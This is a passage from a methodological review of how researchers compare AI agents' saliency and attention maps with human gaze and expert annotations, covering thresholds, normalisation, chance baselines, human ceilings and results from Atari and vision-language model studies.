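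Something similar happens in Shi and colleagues' data. They also report the pointing game for the mask of robot and objects, which amounts to the strictest possible threshold because it uses only the top patch. OpenVLA's top patch fell inside the mask 96% of the time and π0.5's 63%. But π0.5 had the higher IoU on the same kind of mask when the top tenth of patches was used. OpenVLA's attention seems to peak in the right place more reliably, while π0.5's covers more of the relevant area.

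Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven ways of explaining a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions and found that their ranking changed with the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.3, XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image, had an IoU of 0.278, and LIME was fourth with 0.157. At 0.7, XRAI had fallen to 0.148 and LIME was first, still with 0.157. LIME's score was the same at every cut-off reported, presumably because its maps had only two values and every cut-off between them gives the same region.

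Aksoy computes the IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve, which is 0.184 for XRAI and 0.141 for LIME. This is better than relying on one cut-off, but calling it threshold-free is a slight overstatement because the area still depends on how the researcher scales the map. The area is also lower than the average IoU because the cut-offs span a range of only 0.9, so a constant IoU of 0.157 gives an area of 0.141. This entirely explains the 10% difference that Aksoy reports between LIME's area and its IoU. Dividing the area by 0.9 would correct it without changing the ranking.

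Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, used artificial maps to isolate the effect of the cut-off. For each of 300 target masks, they made four kinds of map: balanced maps, maps with weak values on the target, maps that spread beyond the target, and maps that missed small parts. They changed only the cut-off rule.

| Rule | Balanced | Weak | Spread out | Small parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
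| Cut-off 0.25 | 0.596 | 0.792 | 0.427 | 0.508 |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.552 |
| Cut-off 0.75 | 0.468 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.456 |
| Average over cut-offs | 0.438 | 0.333 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Best cut-off | 0.716 | 0.792 | 0.535 | 0.555 |

A different kind of map scores highest at each of the three fixed cut-offs. The weak maps rank last at 0.5 but first if the researcher reports the result at the best cut-off, because they match the targets very well over a narrow range of cut-offs and badly elsewhere. Averaging over cut-offs ranks all four kinds in the same order as a cut-off of 0.5.

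Scores for real maps can differ just as sharply between thresholds. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2023) compared two explanation methods on thyroid ultrasound scans. Grad-CAM++ led D-RISE by 49.6 to 12.1 on an IoU that used Otsu's method, but D-RISE led by 63.4 to 47.7 on a score that took the top N pixels and adapted to the size of the target. The threshold is probably not the only cause of this reversal, since the two scores may differ in other ways too.

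### Thresholds hidden in the map

The same cut-off of 0.5 can select different pixels in two papers, because the steps that prepare a map also affect which pixels pass. One such step is normalisation, which rescales the values to a common range. For example, Iyer and colleagues' object scores can be negative, so suppose that in a frame of Ms. Pac-Man a pellet scores 1, a ghost −3 and everything else 0.

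- Min-max normalisation moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The pellet gets 1, the irrelevant objects 0.75 and the ghost 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 keeps everything except the ghost.
- Dividing by the maximum leaves the pellet at 1 and the irrelevant objects at 0, so only the pellet passes.
- Taking absolute values first gives the ghost 1 and the pellet 0.33, so only the ghost passes.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that this happens in practice. In some photographs, a small area with exceptionally low values raised the rest of the min-max map so much that nearly the whole image counted as the object. On a set of bird photographs, they compared ordinary class activation maps, which come from a classifier's last layer, with maps from a classifier trained on images with random patches hidden. The ordinary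 maps scored slightly higher under min-max normalisation (61.1% against 60.6%) but lower when the researchers divided by the maximum instead (62.4% against 65.4%). Each figure used the best cut-off for its maps, so tuning the cut-off did not remove the effect.

The squaring in Greydanus and colleagues' blur score has a similar effect, because a pixel reaches half of the maximum only if its unsquared change is at least 71% of the largest one. Squaring and either kind of rescaling don't affect a rule that keeps the top 25 pixels, because they preserve the pixels' order. Taking absolute values can change the order, as it does with the ghost.

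Enlarging a coarse map to the size of the screen sets a minimum region size. Suppose an agent has a 7-by-7 attention grid and puts all its attention on the cell that contains a 5-by-5-pixel ball. If the researcher stretches the grid over the 84-by-84 frame, the cell covers 12 by 12 pixels, and its IoU with the ball is at most 25/144, or 0.17. Smooth (bilinear) enlargement turns the cell into a peak with sloping sides. A cut-off at half of the maximum then keeps about 88 pixels, and one at a fifth keeps about 275. Nikulin and colleagues' display is coarser. One location covers 36 by 36 pixels, so its IoU with the ball is at most 0.019. The blur maps that Guo and colleagues used have a score at every fifth pixel, so the ball contains only one measured point. They compared maps by correlation, which needs no cut-off but is still limited by the coarse maps.

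The width of any blur applied afterwards matters too. If a researcher smooths a single point with a Gaussian blur of width σ, the region above a fraction f of the peak has an area of

A = 2πσ² ln(1/f)

When f is one half, the region covers 17 pixels for a σ of 2 pixels, 70 for a σ of 4 and 279 for a σ of 8. Raising σ from 2 to 8 therefore expands the region from smaller than the ball to 11 times its size, even though the stated cut-off is the same. Choe and colleagues found that heavy blurring improved the scores of gradient maps on photographs, where the objects are large. It would probably lower them for a Breakout ball. The formula also applies to the blurred spots in a gaze map.

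### Tuning the threshold on the scored images

Many researchers avoid choosing a cut-off in advance by trying several and reporting the best. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tried values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 to find the best one for each method of explaining an image classifier. One of their scores was the share of images in which a box around the region had an IoU above 0.5 with a human-drawn box. For this score, the best value was 0.05 for both methods tested. They found this value using 150 correctly classified images and do not describe using a separate set to choose it.

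Choosing the cut-off and scoring it on the same images biases the result upwards, because the highest of 19 scores is partly due to chance. With 150 images, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The bias from tuning the cut-off alone is probably modest, because neighbouring cut-offs give similar regions and chance affects their scores in much the same way. The bias grows if the researcher also tunes the blur and the normalisation, or sets a separate cut-off for each image. When Pang and Zhao replaced the single best cut-off with a separate one for each image, the score of the balanced maps rose from 0.716 to 0.762.

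The more serious problem is that a researcher who picks the cut-off that best fits the human regions has used those regions to decide what counts as the agent's region. The tuned score is therefore the best agreement obtainable from the map, rather than the agreement at a cut-off chosen for an independent reason. The value of 0.05 probably reflects the human boxes, which enclose whole objects, more than how much of the image the classifier needed. It was also the lowest value tried, so a lower one might have scored better.

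A fixed cut-off, by contrast, can favour one method over another. Choe and colleagues found that the best value varied widely with the images and the network, so a new method could seem to improve on an old one only because its maps happened to suit the usual 0.2. When they gave every method its own best cut-off or used a measure that needs no cut-off, five newer methods averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below the original class activation maps. They tuned the methods' other settings on separate images, but their box score still uses the best cut-off on the test images, which is fair between methods but inflates every score somewhat.

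*AutoThreshold* (2026) compares a fixed cut-off of 0.5, a cut-off chosen on validation images, and Otsu's method applied to each image. It also uses a cut-off chosen with the correct answers, but only as an upper bound. In a game, the frames used to choose a cut-off and those used for scoring should come from different episodes, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Counting an image as a success when its IoU exceeds 0.5 adds a second threshold. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that IoUs of 49.9% and 1% then both count as zero. On the bird photographs, one method had a success rate of 98.45% but an IoU of 73.12%. The success rate would be hard to interpret for small objects in Atari, where a one-pixel error can lower the IoU below 0.5.

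### How robust Shared Interest is

Boggust and colleagues say that their method, Shared Interest, is robust to how a researcher turns scores into a region. In the main part of the paper, they support this by finding interesting cases with every rule they use: one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps, the top five patches for LIME, and the 85% confidence rule for beer reviews.

They are more cautious in their appendix, where they say that the scores depend on the threshold, that researchers should compare scores only within one rule, and that the cutoffs for "high" and "low" must change with the rule. They also warn against fixed percentages when the human regions vary a lot in size. The eight patterns keep turning up when the rule changes, but this doesn't show that a given decision keeps its pattern.

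In the chess example, the pattern assigned to Agent A's decision changes easily with the threshold. If we keep the top two pieces in its map, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, which counts as a "sufficient subset" if the move was right. If we keep the top eight, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, which counts as "context dependent". A useful robustness test would be to count how many decisions change pattern when the threshold rule changes.

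The appendix also says that stricter cut-offs lower the IoU, which is true when the human region is large, as it often is in photographs of vehicles. When the human region is a small ball, a stricter cut-off raises the highest possible IoU until the agent's region is as small as the ball.

### Fixing a rule

It is safest to write down the rule before computing any agreement scores, along with the normalisation, the method of enlargement and the width of any blur. If the rule needs tuning, the frames can come from separate episodes. Pang and Zhao add that papers should state how they score cases where both regions are empty, which are common in games if people can leave quiet frames unmarked. A fifth of their masks were empty, and the balanced maps scored 0.700, 0.875 or 0.900 depending on whether such cases counted as zero, were excluded or counted as one.

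To test whether the agent and people pick out the same places, it makes sense to give the agent's region the same area as the human region in each frame. This removes the size ceiling and treats all agents alike. Precision and recall are then equal, and if both are p, the IoU is p/(2 − p). For Agents A and B, p is 0.75 and the IoU is 0.60.

Matching areas can't show how much of the screen an agent relies on, because it assigns the same area to an agent that depends on one piece and an agent that depends on ten. Adding features until the agent repeats its choice comes closer to measuring this, as long as the researcher checks how often the agent makes the same choice with nothing visible. On coarse maps, matching areas can also require an arbitrary selection, such as 25 pixels out of 144 that share one value. It is better to compare these maps on the coarse grid.

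A curve is more informative than one score. If the IoU is plotted against the share of the frame kept, instead of the raw cut-off, squaring the map values and most kinds of normalisation don't change the curve. For an Atari frame with small objects, the shares would need to be closely spaced at the low end, perhaps 0.1%, 0.35%, 1%, 3% and 10%, with the size ceiling drawn on the same plot. If one agent's curve is above the other's throughout, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If the curves cross, the crossing point belongs in the results, along with a graded measure, such as correlation, computed from the maps before any cut-off.

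## Chance levels, simple baselines and human agreement

In the earlier chess example, experts marked 4 of 20 pieces, the agent's region contained 6, and 3 were in both, for an IoU of 0.43. To interpret that number, a researcher needs to know what a map with no information would score and how well the experts agree with each other.

### Chance in chess and Atari

Suppose 4 of the 20 pieces are marked and a program picks 6 pieces at random. Of the 38,760 possible selections, 2,240 contain exactly 3 marked pieces, because there are 4 ways to choose 3 of the 4 marked pieces and 560 ways to choose 3 of the other 16, and 4 × 560 = 2,240. The same calculation gives a probability of 20.7% for no marked pieces, 45.1% for one, 28.2% for two, 5.8% for three and 0.3% for all four. Weighting the IoU of each outcome by its probability gives an expected IoU of about 0.15.

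The result depends heavily on which candidates the program can pick from:

| Candidates for the 6 random picks | Expected IoU | Probability of 3 or more shared |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 squares | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| The 20 pieces | 0.15 | 6% |
| 10 pieces near the action, including the 4 marked | 0.33 | 45% |

The agent's map is the same in all three rows, but its score looks far above chance in the top row and no better than chance in the bottom one. The 64-square comparison is too generous to a method such as SARFA, which can mark only pieces, because it rewards the method for never marking an empty square. The bottom row is the most demanding comparison because a map would score about 0.33 just by finding the right part of the board.

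A single position is weak evidence because the IoU of random picks from the 20 pieces has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Averaging over 100 separate positions gives a standard error of about 0.012. An average of 0.20 would be more than four standard errors above chance but would still match the human regions poorly. A map that marks all 20 pieces also scores 0.20, so the random regions need to be the same size as the agent's.

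In Atari, picking individual pixels at random is a poor model of chance, because saliency maps highlight connected patches. Suppose the ball and the agent's region are both 5-by-5 boxes on an 84-by-84 screen. An IoU of 0.43 requires 15 shared pixels. Twenty-five scattered pixels would practically never reach that, but a randomly placed box would in 13 of 6,400 positions, or about 20 times in 10,000 frames. Moving the agent's actual map to a random position keeps its shape and gives a more realistic chance level.

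### Simple maps that score well

Random maps are easy to beat, so a more useful comparison is with simple rules that could produce agreement without any understanding of the game:

| Baseline | Possible reason for agreement |
|---|---|
| Centre of the screen | People tend to look near the middle |
| Player's avatar | Both maps mark the character that the player controls |
| All moving objects | Both maps pick up whatever changes |
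| Low-level contrast | Both maps pick up edges and bright colours |
| Untrained network | The network responds to certain features before it learns anything |
| Human regions from other frames | People look at the same few places in most frames |

A simple map of the image centre is often a strong baseline for predicting gaze. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) tested six gaze-prediction programs on webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults looking at news images. The centre map had a ROC area of 0.715, and the best program had 0.692. On a set of laboratory photographs, the best program scored 0.905 and the centre map 0.828, so this baseline has to be measured separately for each dataset. For a game, the average gaze map from other episodes is a sensible baseline, since players may usually look somewhere other than the exact middle.

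The avatar is a weaker baseline for gaze in Atari because, as Guo and colleagues note, players rarely look at it. It would probably do better against experts' marks, since an expert would usually include the paddle in Breakout. In some games the avatar and the centre are the same baseline. In the video-game clips analysed in *Understanding spatial correlation in eye-fixation maps for visual attention in videos* (2019), for example, the camera keeps the character near the middle of the screen. The closest equivalent in chess is to mark the piece that moves and any piece it attacks, which might well match experts' marks on many puzzles.

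Motion and contrast baselines matter in Atari because the important objects often move and stand out against a plain background. Guo and colleagues included both, along with untrained networks. Contrast can even do well in tests of faithfulness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) compared four saliency methods for an image classifier with edge detection, which ignores the classifier. In a test that first erased the pixels each method ranked least important, edge detection was one of the two best methods. It ranks large areas of even colour as unimportant, and erasing those removes little information.

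### Human regions from other frames

A shuffled baseline compares the agent's map for one frame with the human region from another. If the score is barely lower than it is for matched frames, the agreement depends little on what is happening in the frame. Shuffled ROC area includes this control by taking its comparison locations from other frames.

Suppose a screen has 100 cells, players look at one cell 60% of the time, and the agent's map highlights that cell in every frame. The ROC area is about 0.80 if the comparison points are drawn at random from the whole screen. It falls to exactly 0.50 if they are drawn from where players looked in other frames, because 60% of those points are also in the highlighted cell.

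When compared with real gaze in Seaquest, one of the designs that Nikulin and colleagues tested had a normalised scanpath saliency of 0.56, above the chance value of 0, but a shuffled ROC area of 0.45, below the chance value of 0.50. Its apparent agreement with gaze probably came from highlighting places where players often look.

Bylinskii and colleagues give scores for several baselines on photographs. "Shuffled map" here means a human gaze map from a different photograph:

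| Map | Correlation | ROC area | Shuffled ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of people (estimated) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| One person | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centre | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Shuffled map | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Random values | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On ordinary ROC area, the centre predicts people's gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does, but on shuffled ROC area the centre scores close to chance while the other person's gaze stays well above it. A drawback of the shuffled measure is that an agent gets little credit for relying on the ball when the ball is in its usual place. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that the measure penalises maps that include a centre bias, so both versions are worth reporting.

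The other frames should come from a similar stage of the game but a different episode, because the next frame often falls within the same fixation. *CR-Eyes* partly accounts for game stage by cutting human episodes to the average length of its agent's episodes for one comparison.

### The human ceiling

People disagree about where to look and what matters, so even a perfectly human-like agent would not score 1. There are two common ways to estimate how high it could score:

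- Leave one person out, compare that person's map with a map built from everyone else, and repeat for each person. The average is the ceiling.
- Split the people into two random halves, compare the halves' average maps, and repeat with many random splits.

The agent must then be scored against the same reference as the people. Scoring an expert's marks against a majority vote that includes that expert makes the human ceiling too high. In an extreme case, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, set their upper bound by comparing each person's gaze record with itself, which gives a normalised scanpath saliency of 6.05. Always looking at the centre scores 1.15, which seems to be only a fifth of the way from their lower bound to human level. An upper bound based on comparing different people would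 be lower and would make the centre policy look stronger.

With a baseline b and a ceiling c, a raw score s becomes

R = (s − b) / (c − b)

so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means as good as another person. Suppose the average chess expert has an IoU of 0.65 with the others. The agent's 0.43 is then 56% of the way from random pieces to the experts, but only 31% of the way if the baseline is random pieces near the action.

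Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011), in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection*, estimated both bounds for 48 people looking at photographs. Their baseline was where people tend to look in other images, and their ceiling came from leaving one person out:

| Photographs | Baseline ROC area | Ceiling | R for a raw score of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 0.729 | 0.802 | 0.29 |
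| Urban scenes | 0.673 | 0.846 | 0.45 |

The same raw score is clearly better on urban scenes. Averaging the scores before computing R is safer than averaging R over frames, because R becomes huge or negative in frames where the ceiling is close to the baseline.

Some studies use 1 as the ceiling rather than the level of human agreement. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) divides the improvement in correlation by the gap between the starting correlation and 1. If the correlation between people is only 0.6, a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 covers half of the achievable distance, but this formula gives 17%. The study also measures how much viewers agree on each image, and uses this to check whether the improvement comes mainly from images with one obvious thing to look at.

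Wilming and colleagues found that the ceiling levels off at about 20 people, and that 25 people and 32 images are enough for the baseline. Atari-HEAD has four players and the chess puzzles had three experts, so ceilings from either would probably be too low and make agents look better than they are. In Atari, each person's game also unfolds differently, so two players rarely see the same frame. Measuring a ceiling there would require several people to continue from the same saved positions.

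Ceilings also come in different units. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), for example, reports a split-half ceiling of 1.97 bits per fixation.

### A centre map that beat trained networks

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to caption photographs and compared the networks' attention weights with the gaze of 49 people on 200 images. People and networks described the scene in one task and, in the other (the social task), what a person in the picture was paying attention to. Two networks wrote captions with a transformer and two with an LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from word to word.

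The human ceiling was the average rank correlation between two participants, 0.272 for the social task and 0.248 for the description task. The LSTM networks reached 81% to 89% of it and the transformer networks about half to three-quarters. Christian and colleagues then tested simple baselines, including a centre map made by averaging people's gaze on the other 199 images. They also removed the centre's contribution from both the model's map and the human map, and recomputed the ceiling in the same way:

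| Map | Social task | Social, centre removed | Description task | Description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network with the best raw score | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Weakest transformer network | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Centre map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the image | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Molmo, a large pretrained model | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |

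In the description task, the centre map beat all four trained networks. In the social task, simply marking every person also beat them. The networks still agreed with people after the centre was taken out, so they had learned something about the individual images, but much less than one might infer from the 89%.

The best network's attention map was also almost flat. It spread attention nearly evenly over about 195 of the 196 patches in each image, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26 patches. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so tiny differences between patches were enough for a high score.

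The ceiling itself makes the networks look better than they would against a group of people. One person's gaze is a noisy guide to another's, and a smooth map can beat it. If each person's map combines a pattern everyone shares with independent personal variation, and two people correlate at r, then the expected correlation between one person and the average of n others is

c = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

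For the 27 people in the social task, this gives a rough idea of how much the choice of ceiling matters:

| Comparison | Ceiling | Best network | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with one other | 0.27 | 0.24 | 89% |
| One person with the average of 26 others | 0.50 | 0.24 | 49% |
| Average of 13 people with the average of 13 others | 0.83 | 0.42 | 51% |

Only the top row uses measured values. The other rows are estimates, and gaze maps won't fit the assumption behind them exactly. But the estimates suggest the network was about halfway to human agreement, rather than nearly there. Christian and colleagues did use split halves for five other measures, and the LSTM networks beat the transformer networks on all of them.

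### Searching for something that isn't there

High agreement can also come from a real but less interesting ability than the one a researcher wants to study. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to point to where they would look in 4,887 photographs. In one condition the models searched for an object such as a bottle, and in the other they studied the scene for a memory test. Ten people had done each task on the same photographs.

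When the object was present, the models' search maps correlated with the human ones at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.70 for Gemma. Zhang notes that this could reflect only an ability to locate the object, since both people and models tend to go straight to it. The stricter test used photographs of scenes where the object would have fitted but was absent, so a model had to pick out places where a bottle, for example, might plausibly be.

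| Photographs | Model | Same task | Model searching, people memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | Qwen | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Object present | Gemma | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Object absent | Qwen | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Object absent | Gemma | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Agreement falls a lot when there is nothing to locate, but stays well above the agreement between mismatched tasks. The mismatched tasks are a useful baseline because the photograph stays the same and only the goal changes. A general tendency to look at the centre or at bright objects would affect both columns, so it can't easily explain the gap.

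Another reference point, a network trained on human gaze, scored 0.68 with the object present and 0.54 with it absent. The two models beat it only with the object present, when locating the object was enough. Zhang's main maps come from the models' answers, and maps from Qwen's and Gemma's internal attention weights agreed with human searches at only 0.21 and 0.15 when the object was absent.

A game version of this test could use Breakout frames from before the ball appears. If people look where they expect the ball to appear and the agent's map highlights the same area, the agreement can't come from detecting the ball.

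### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 samples

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same screen, so their overlap scores are nearly the same. Frames further apart in an episode also share a player, a level and a run of good or bad luck. Treating all frames as independent makes the uncertainty look far too small.

If each episode contributes m frames, and the scores of two frames from the same episode correlate at ρ on average, the effective number of independent frames is roughly

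n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If frames within an episode have a correlation of 0.1, ten episodes of 1,000 frames give about as much information as 99 independent frames. The true standard error is about ten times the one computed by treating all 10,000 frames as independent. Recording more frames from the same episodes hardly reduces this error, so more episodes are needed.

Guo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.924 ± 0.001 (n = 6,000) between the maps of separately trained agents. The 6,000 values come from ten pairings of five agents on 100 frames in each of six games, and each game's frames come from a single playthrough. The agents' maps may well be very similar, but the margin of 0.001 is much too narrow for a claim about new playthroughs or new games.

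A bootstrap that resamples whole episodes handles this better:

1. Compute the agent's score and the baseline's score for every frame.
2. Draw as many episodes as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, and keep all the frames of each one.
3. Recompute the averages and the difference between agent and baseline.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

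A researcher comparing two agents' maps should compute both on the same frames and resample them together. If the claim is about a training method, they also have to train several agents and resample those.

Claims about people in general require resampling people, as Sirotkina does with 2,000 random draws of viewers. This works badly for Atari-HEAD because its four players allow only 35 different combinations, so showing each player's result separately is more informative. Zhang treats photographs as the independent units, which is reasonable for generalising to new photographs, but the narrow intervals don't show how much the results would change with ten other people.

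Scores can also differ widely between frames even when the interval around their average is narrow. Tomsett and colleagues tested saliency methods on 10,000 images and found very precise averages, yet the ranking of the methods varied widely from image to image. The highest consistency they found was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means random rankings and 1 means the same ranking on every image. Plotting the scores of individual frames or episodes next to the average would show this variation.

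## What comparisons of game agents with humans have found

As Atari agents learn to play, their saliency maps become more like human gaze maps, though the resemblance stays modest. Guo and colleagues found this in the largest early study, which compared 540 agents with predicted human gaze in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They also found that agents with more human-like maps tend to score higher, but later results suggest that this link is weaker.

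### Similarity during training

All the agents in the main experiments learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The 540 agents probably include copies saved partway through training, because six games, five random seeds and seven values of one training setting make only 210 runs. For each game, Guo and colleagues recorded a trained agent playing until the game ended, drew 100 frames from the recording, and made blur maps of the other agents on the same frames. They then averaged the maps from the five seeds.

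The agents' maps had an average correlation (CC) with the human maps of 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it. Squaring these averages gives the share of the variation in one map that the other accounts for, which rose from about 3% to 10%. Agents trained from different seeds agreed with each other much more closely, at 0.924. Some of that agreement probably comes from the network design and the blur method, which all the agents share. Measuring the agreement between untrained networks with different seeds would show how much.

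Similarity to human gaze also tracked the game score. Over ten stages of training, the two correlated at 0.813 on average when CC measured the similarity and at 0.790 when the KL divergence did. For comparison, Guo and colleagues replaced the human map with a map of motion between frames, which lowered the CC figure to 0.404, and with a map of eye-catching colours, brightness and edges, which lowered it to −0.258. The averages hide large differences between games:

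| Game | Score and similarity to gaze | Score and similarity to motion | Score and similarity to colours and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 | −0.661 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 | −0.078 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 | 0.688 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 | −0.586 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 | −0.653 |

The comparison omits Montezuma's Revenge because the agents never scored a point in it. In Breakout, motion predicts the agents' attention almost as well as human gaze does, so the result may show little more than that agents learn to attend to a moving ball. Seaquest gives the best evidence that human gaze adds something, since neither simple map can replace it.

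Guo and colleagues conclude that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. The correlations don't establish this, because score and similarity both rise with training time, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. If an agent scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 at ten stages of training, its scores would correlate at 0.93 with the stage numbers 1 to 10. Similarity to the motion and colour maps doesn't rise with the score in every game, which partly answers this objection. A better test would correlate the changes from one stage to the next, or compare agents trained for the same length of time.

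In an appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis on frames from human play, using recorded eye positions instead of predicted ones. For recall, one of the measures, a pixel is part of the agent's region if its value is above the map's average. In Freeway the correlations remained high (0.88 for recall and 0.90 for KL). In Breakout they were 0.58 for recall and 0.64 for KL, and only the KL correlation was statistically significant. In Frostbite they were −0.46 and 0.34, and neither was significant. The Frostbite results don't seem to support the paper's statement that using human data does not affect its main conclusions.

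### Short-sighted agents look more human

The setting with seven values was the discount factor γ, which determines how heavily an agent weights later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value if γ is 0.99, the usual choice, and 0.5% if γ is 0.9.

Averaged over the games, the agents' maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9. With larger values, the maps also highlighted things that matter only in the long run, such as the number of lives left in Breakout or the oxygen gauge in Seaquest. The best value was 0.5 in Seaquest, 0.5 or 0.7 in Frostbite depending on the measure, and 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge.

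Players keep track of the oxygen level mostly from memory, so eye-tracking misses much of their use of it. A far-sighted agent whose map highlights the gauge is therefore scored as less similar to the player, even though both are using the oxygen level. This explains at least part of the advantage of γ = 0.9, so that advantage does not show that people plan only a few steps ahead.

Agents with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man than agents with the usual 0.99, although 0.99 gave the best score in most of the games. Guo and colleagues suggest that a little short-sightedness helps an agent concentrate on urgent threats. That may be right, but γ also changes how easily an agent learns from its rewards, which could raise the score whether or not its attention changes.

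### Mistakes and unfamiliar frames

Guo and colleagues also used the comparison to explain why agents lose lives. They call a mistake "bad perception" if the agent's map matches human gaze less closely than usual just before the agent loses a life, and "bad policy" if it matches more closely.

They collected 100 such frames in each game except Freeway, which the agent plays almost perfectly. The match was worse than usual in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, and better than usual in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. In one Frostbite frame, the agent's map highlights the entrance of an igloo while an enemy closes in on the player's character. In a Seaquest frame, both maps highlight the empty oxygen gauge, but the agent still fails to refill it in time.

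These examples are persuasive, but the general rule assumes that human gaze marks what the agent needs. Players rarely look at their own character because they already know where it is. An agent that works mostly from the current frames may have to locate the character every time, so its attention map would match human gaze less closely even if it perceived the game correctly.

The closer match in Ms. Pac-Man may simply reflect how near the ghost is to Pac-Man. Just before a ghost catches Pac-Man, the two are next to each other, so any sensible map will highlight that spot. Agreement would then rise before a death even if the agent's mistake was to enter a dead end two seconds earlier. Comparing these frames with near misses, where a ghost came equally close but the agent got away, would test this explanation.

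An agent can also attend to the right object and take it for something else. Among the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected is one about a Seaquest agent whose map highlighted a diver, whom the player is supposed to rescue, and which then shot at the diver as if at an enemy. Guo and colleagues' rule would probably count this as bad policy, although the agent's trouble was arguably with perception. (Nobody had tested that claim experimentally either.)

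Guo and colleagues tested agents in unfamiliar situations using frames from late in human games, at scores the agents had never reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear. In one Frostbite frame, people look at a polar bear that the agent had never encountered. Agreement rose in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the late game has more of the same objects, moving faster. In Breakout, CC fell and KL hardly changed, perhaps because the agent still attended to the ball but also reacted to an unfamiliar pattern of bricks.

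This comparison is sounder than the one using frames before lost lives, because its frames come from human play, like those the gaze-predicting network was trained on. The conclusion that new objects are an early obstacle for these agents also fits the examples well. But the late frames differ from the ordinary ones in difficulty and layout as well as in their objects, and Guo and colleagues call for more controlled experiments.

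### When score and similarity come apart

Comparing finished agents avoids some of the problems with training time. Guo and colleagues compared agents that other researchers had trained using six other algorithms, two of them evolutionary. For this test, they cropped the displayed score out of the maps because agents trained with algorithms that estimate action values attend to it. Across 24 agents per game, game score and similarity to human gaze had an average correlation of 0.631.

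The correlation was 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man, 0.743 in Freeway, 0.634 in Breakout, 0.553 in Seaquest and 0.298 in Frostbite. All but the Frostbite correlation were statistically significant. The significance tests assume the 24 agents are independent, but the agents come from only a handful of algorithms, and those from the same algorithm tend to be similar. With only six independent data points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant, and only the one for Ms. Pac-Man does. The effective number of independent data points is presumably between six and 24.

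The five network designs that Nikulin and colleagues compared with recorded gaze provide a different kind of check. Sparse FLS is the standard network with their attention module, and Dense FLS has a finer attention grid. DAQN and RS-PPO adapt earlier designs, and "pooled" means that the network adds up its information over all locations. Two of the measures, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and shuffled ROC area, give these results:

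| Design | Breakout, NSS | Enduro, NSS | Enduro, shuffled ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FLS, pooled | 1.385 (1st) | 0.629 (3rd) | 0.579 (1st) |
| DAQN | 1.344 (2nd) | 0.586 (4th) | 0.527 (5th) |
| RS-PPO | 0.947 (3rd) | 0.922 (2nd) | 0.552 (2nd) |
| Sparse FLS, pooled | 0.747 (4th) | 0.251 (5th) | 0.536 (3rd) |
| Sparse FLS | 0.510 (5th) | 1.588 (1st) | 0.530 (4th) |

Sparse FLS ranks last in one game and first in another, and a different measure moves it from first to fourth. Some of the gaps between designs are also too small to be meaningful. In Breakout, the top design leads by 0.04, but its own results varied by about 0.5 between training runs, so Nikulin and colleagues were right not to name a best design.

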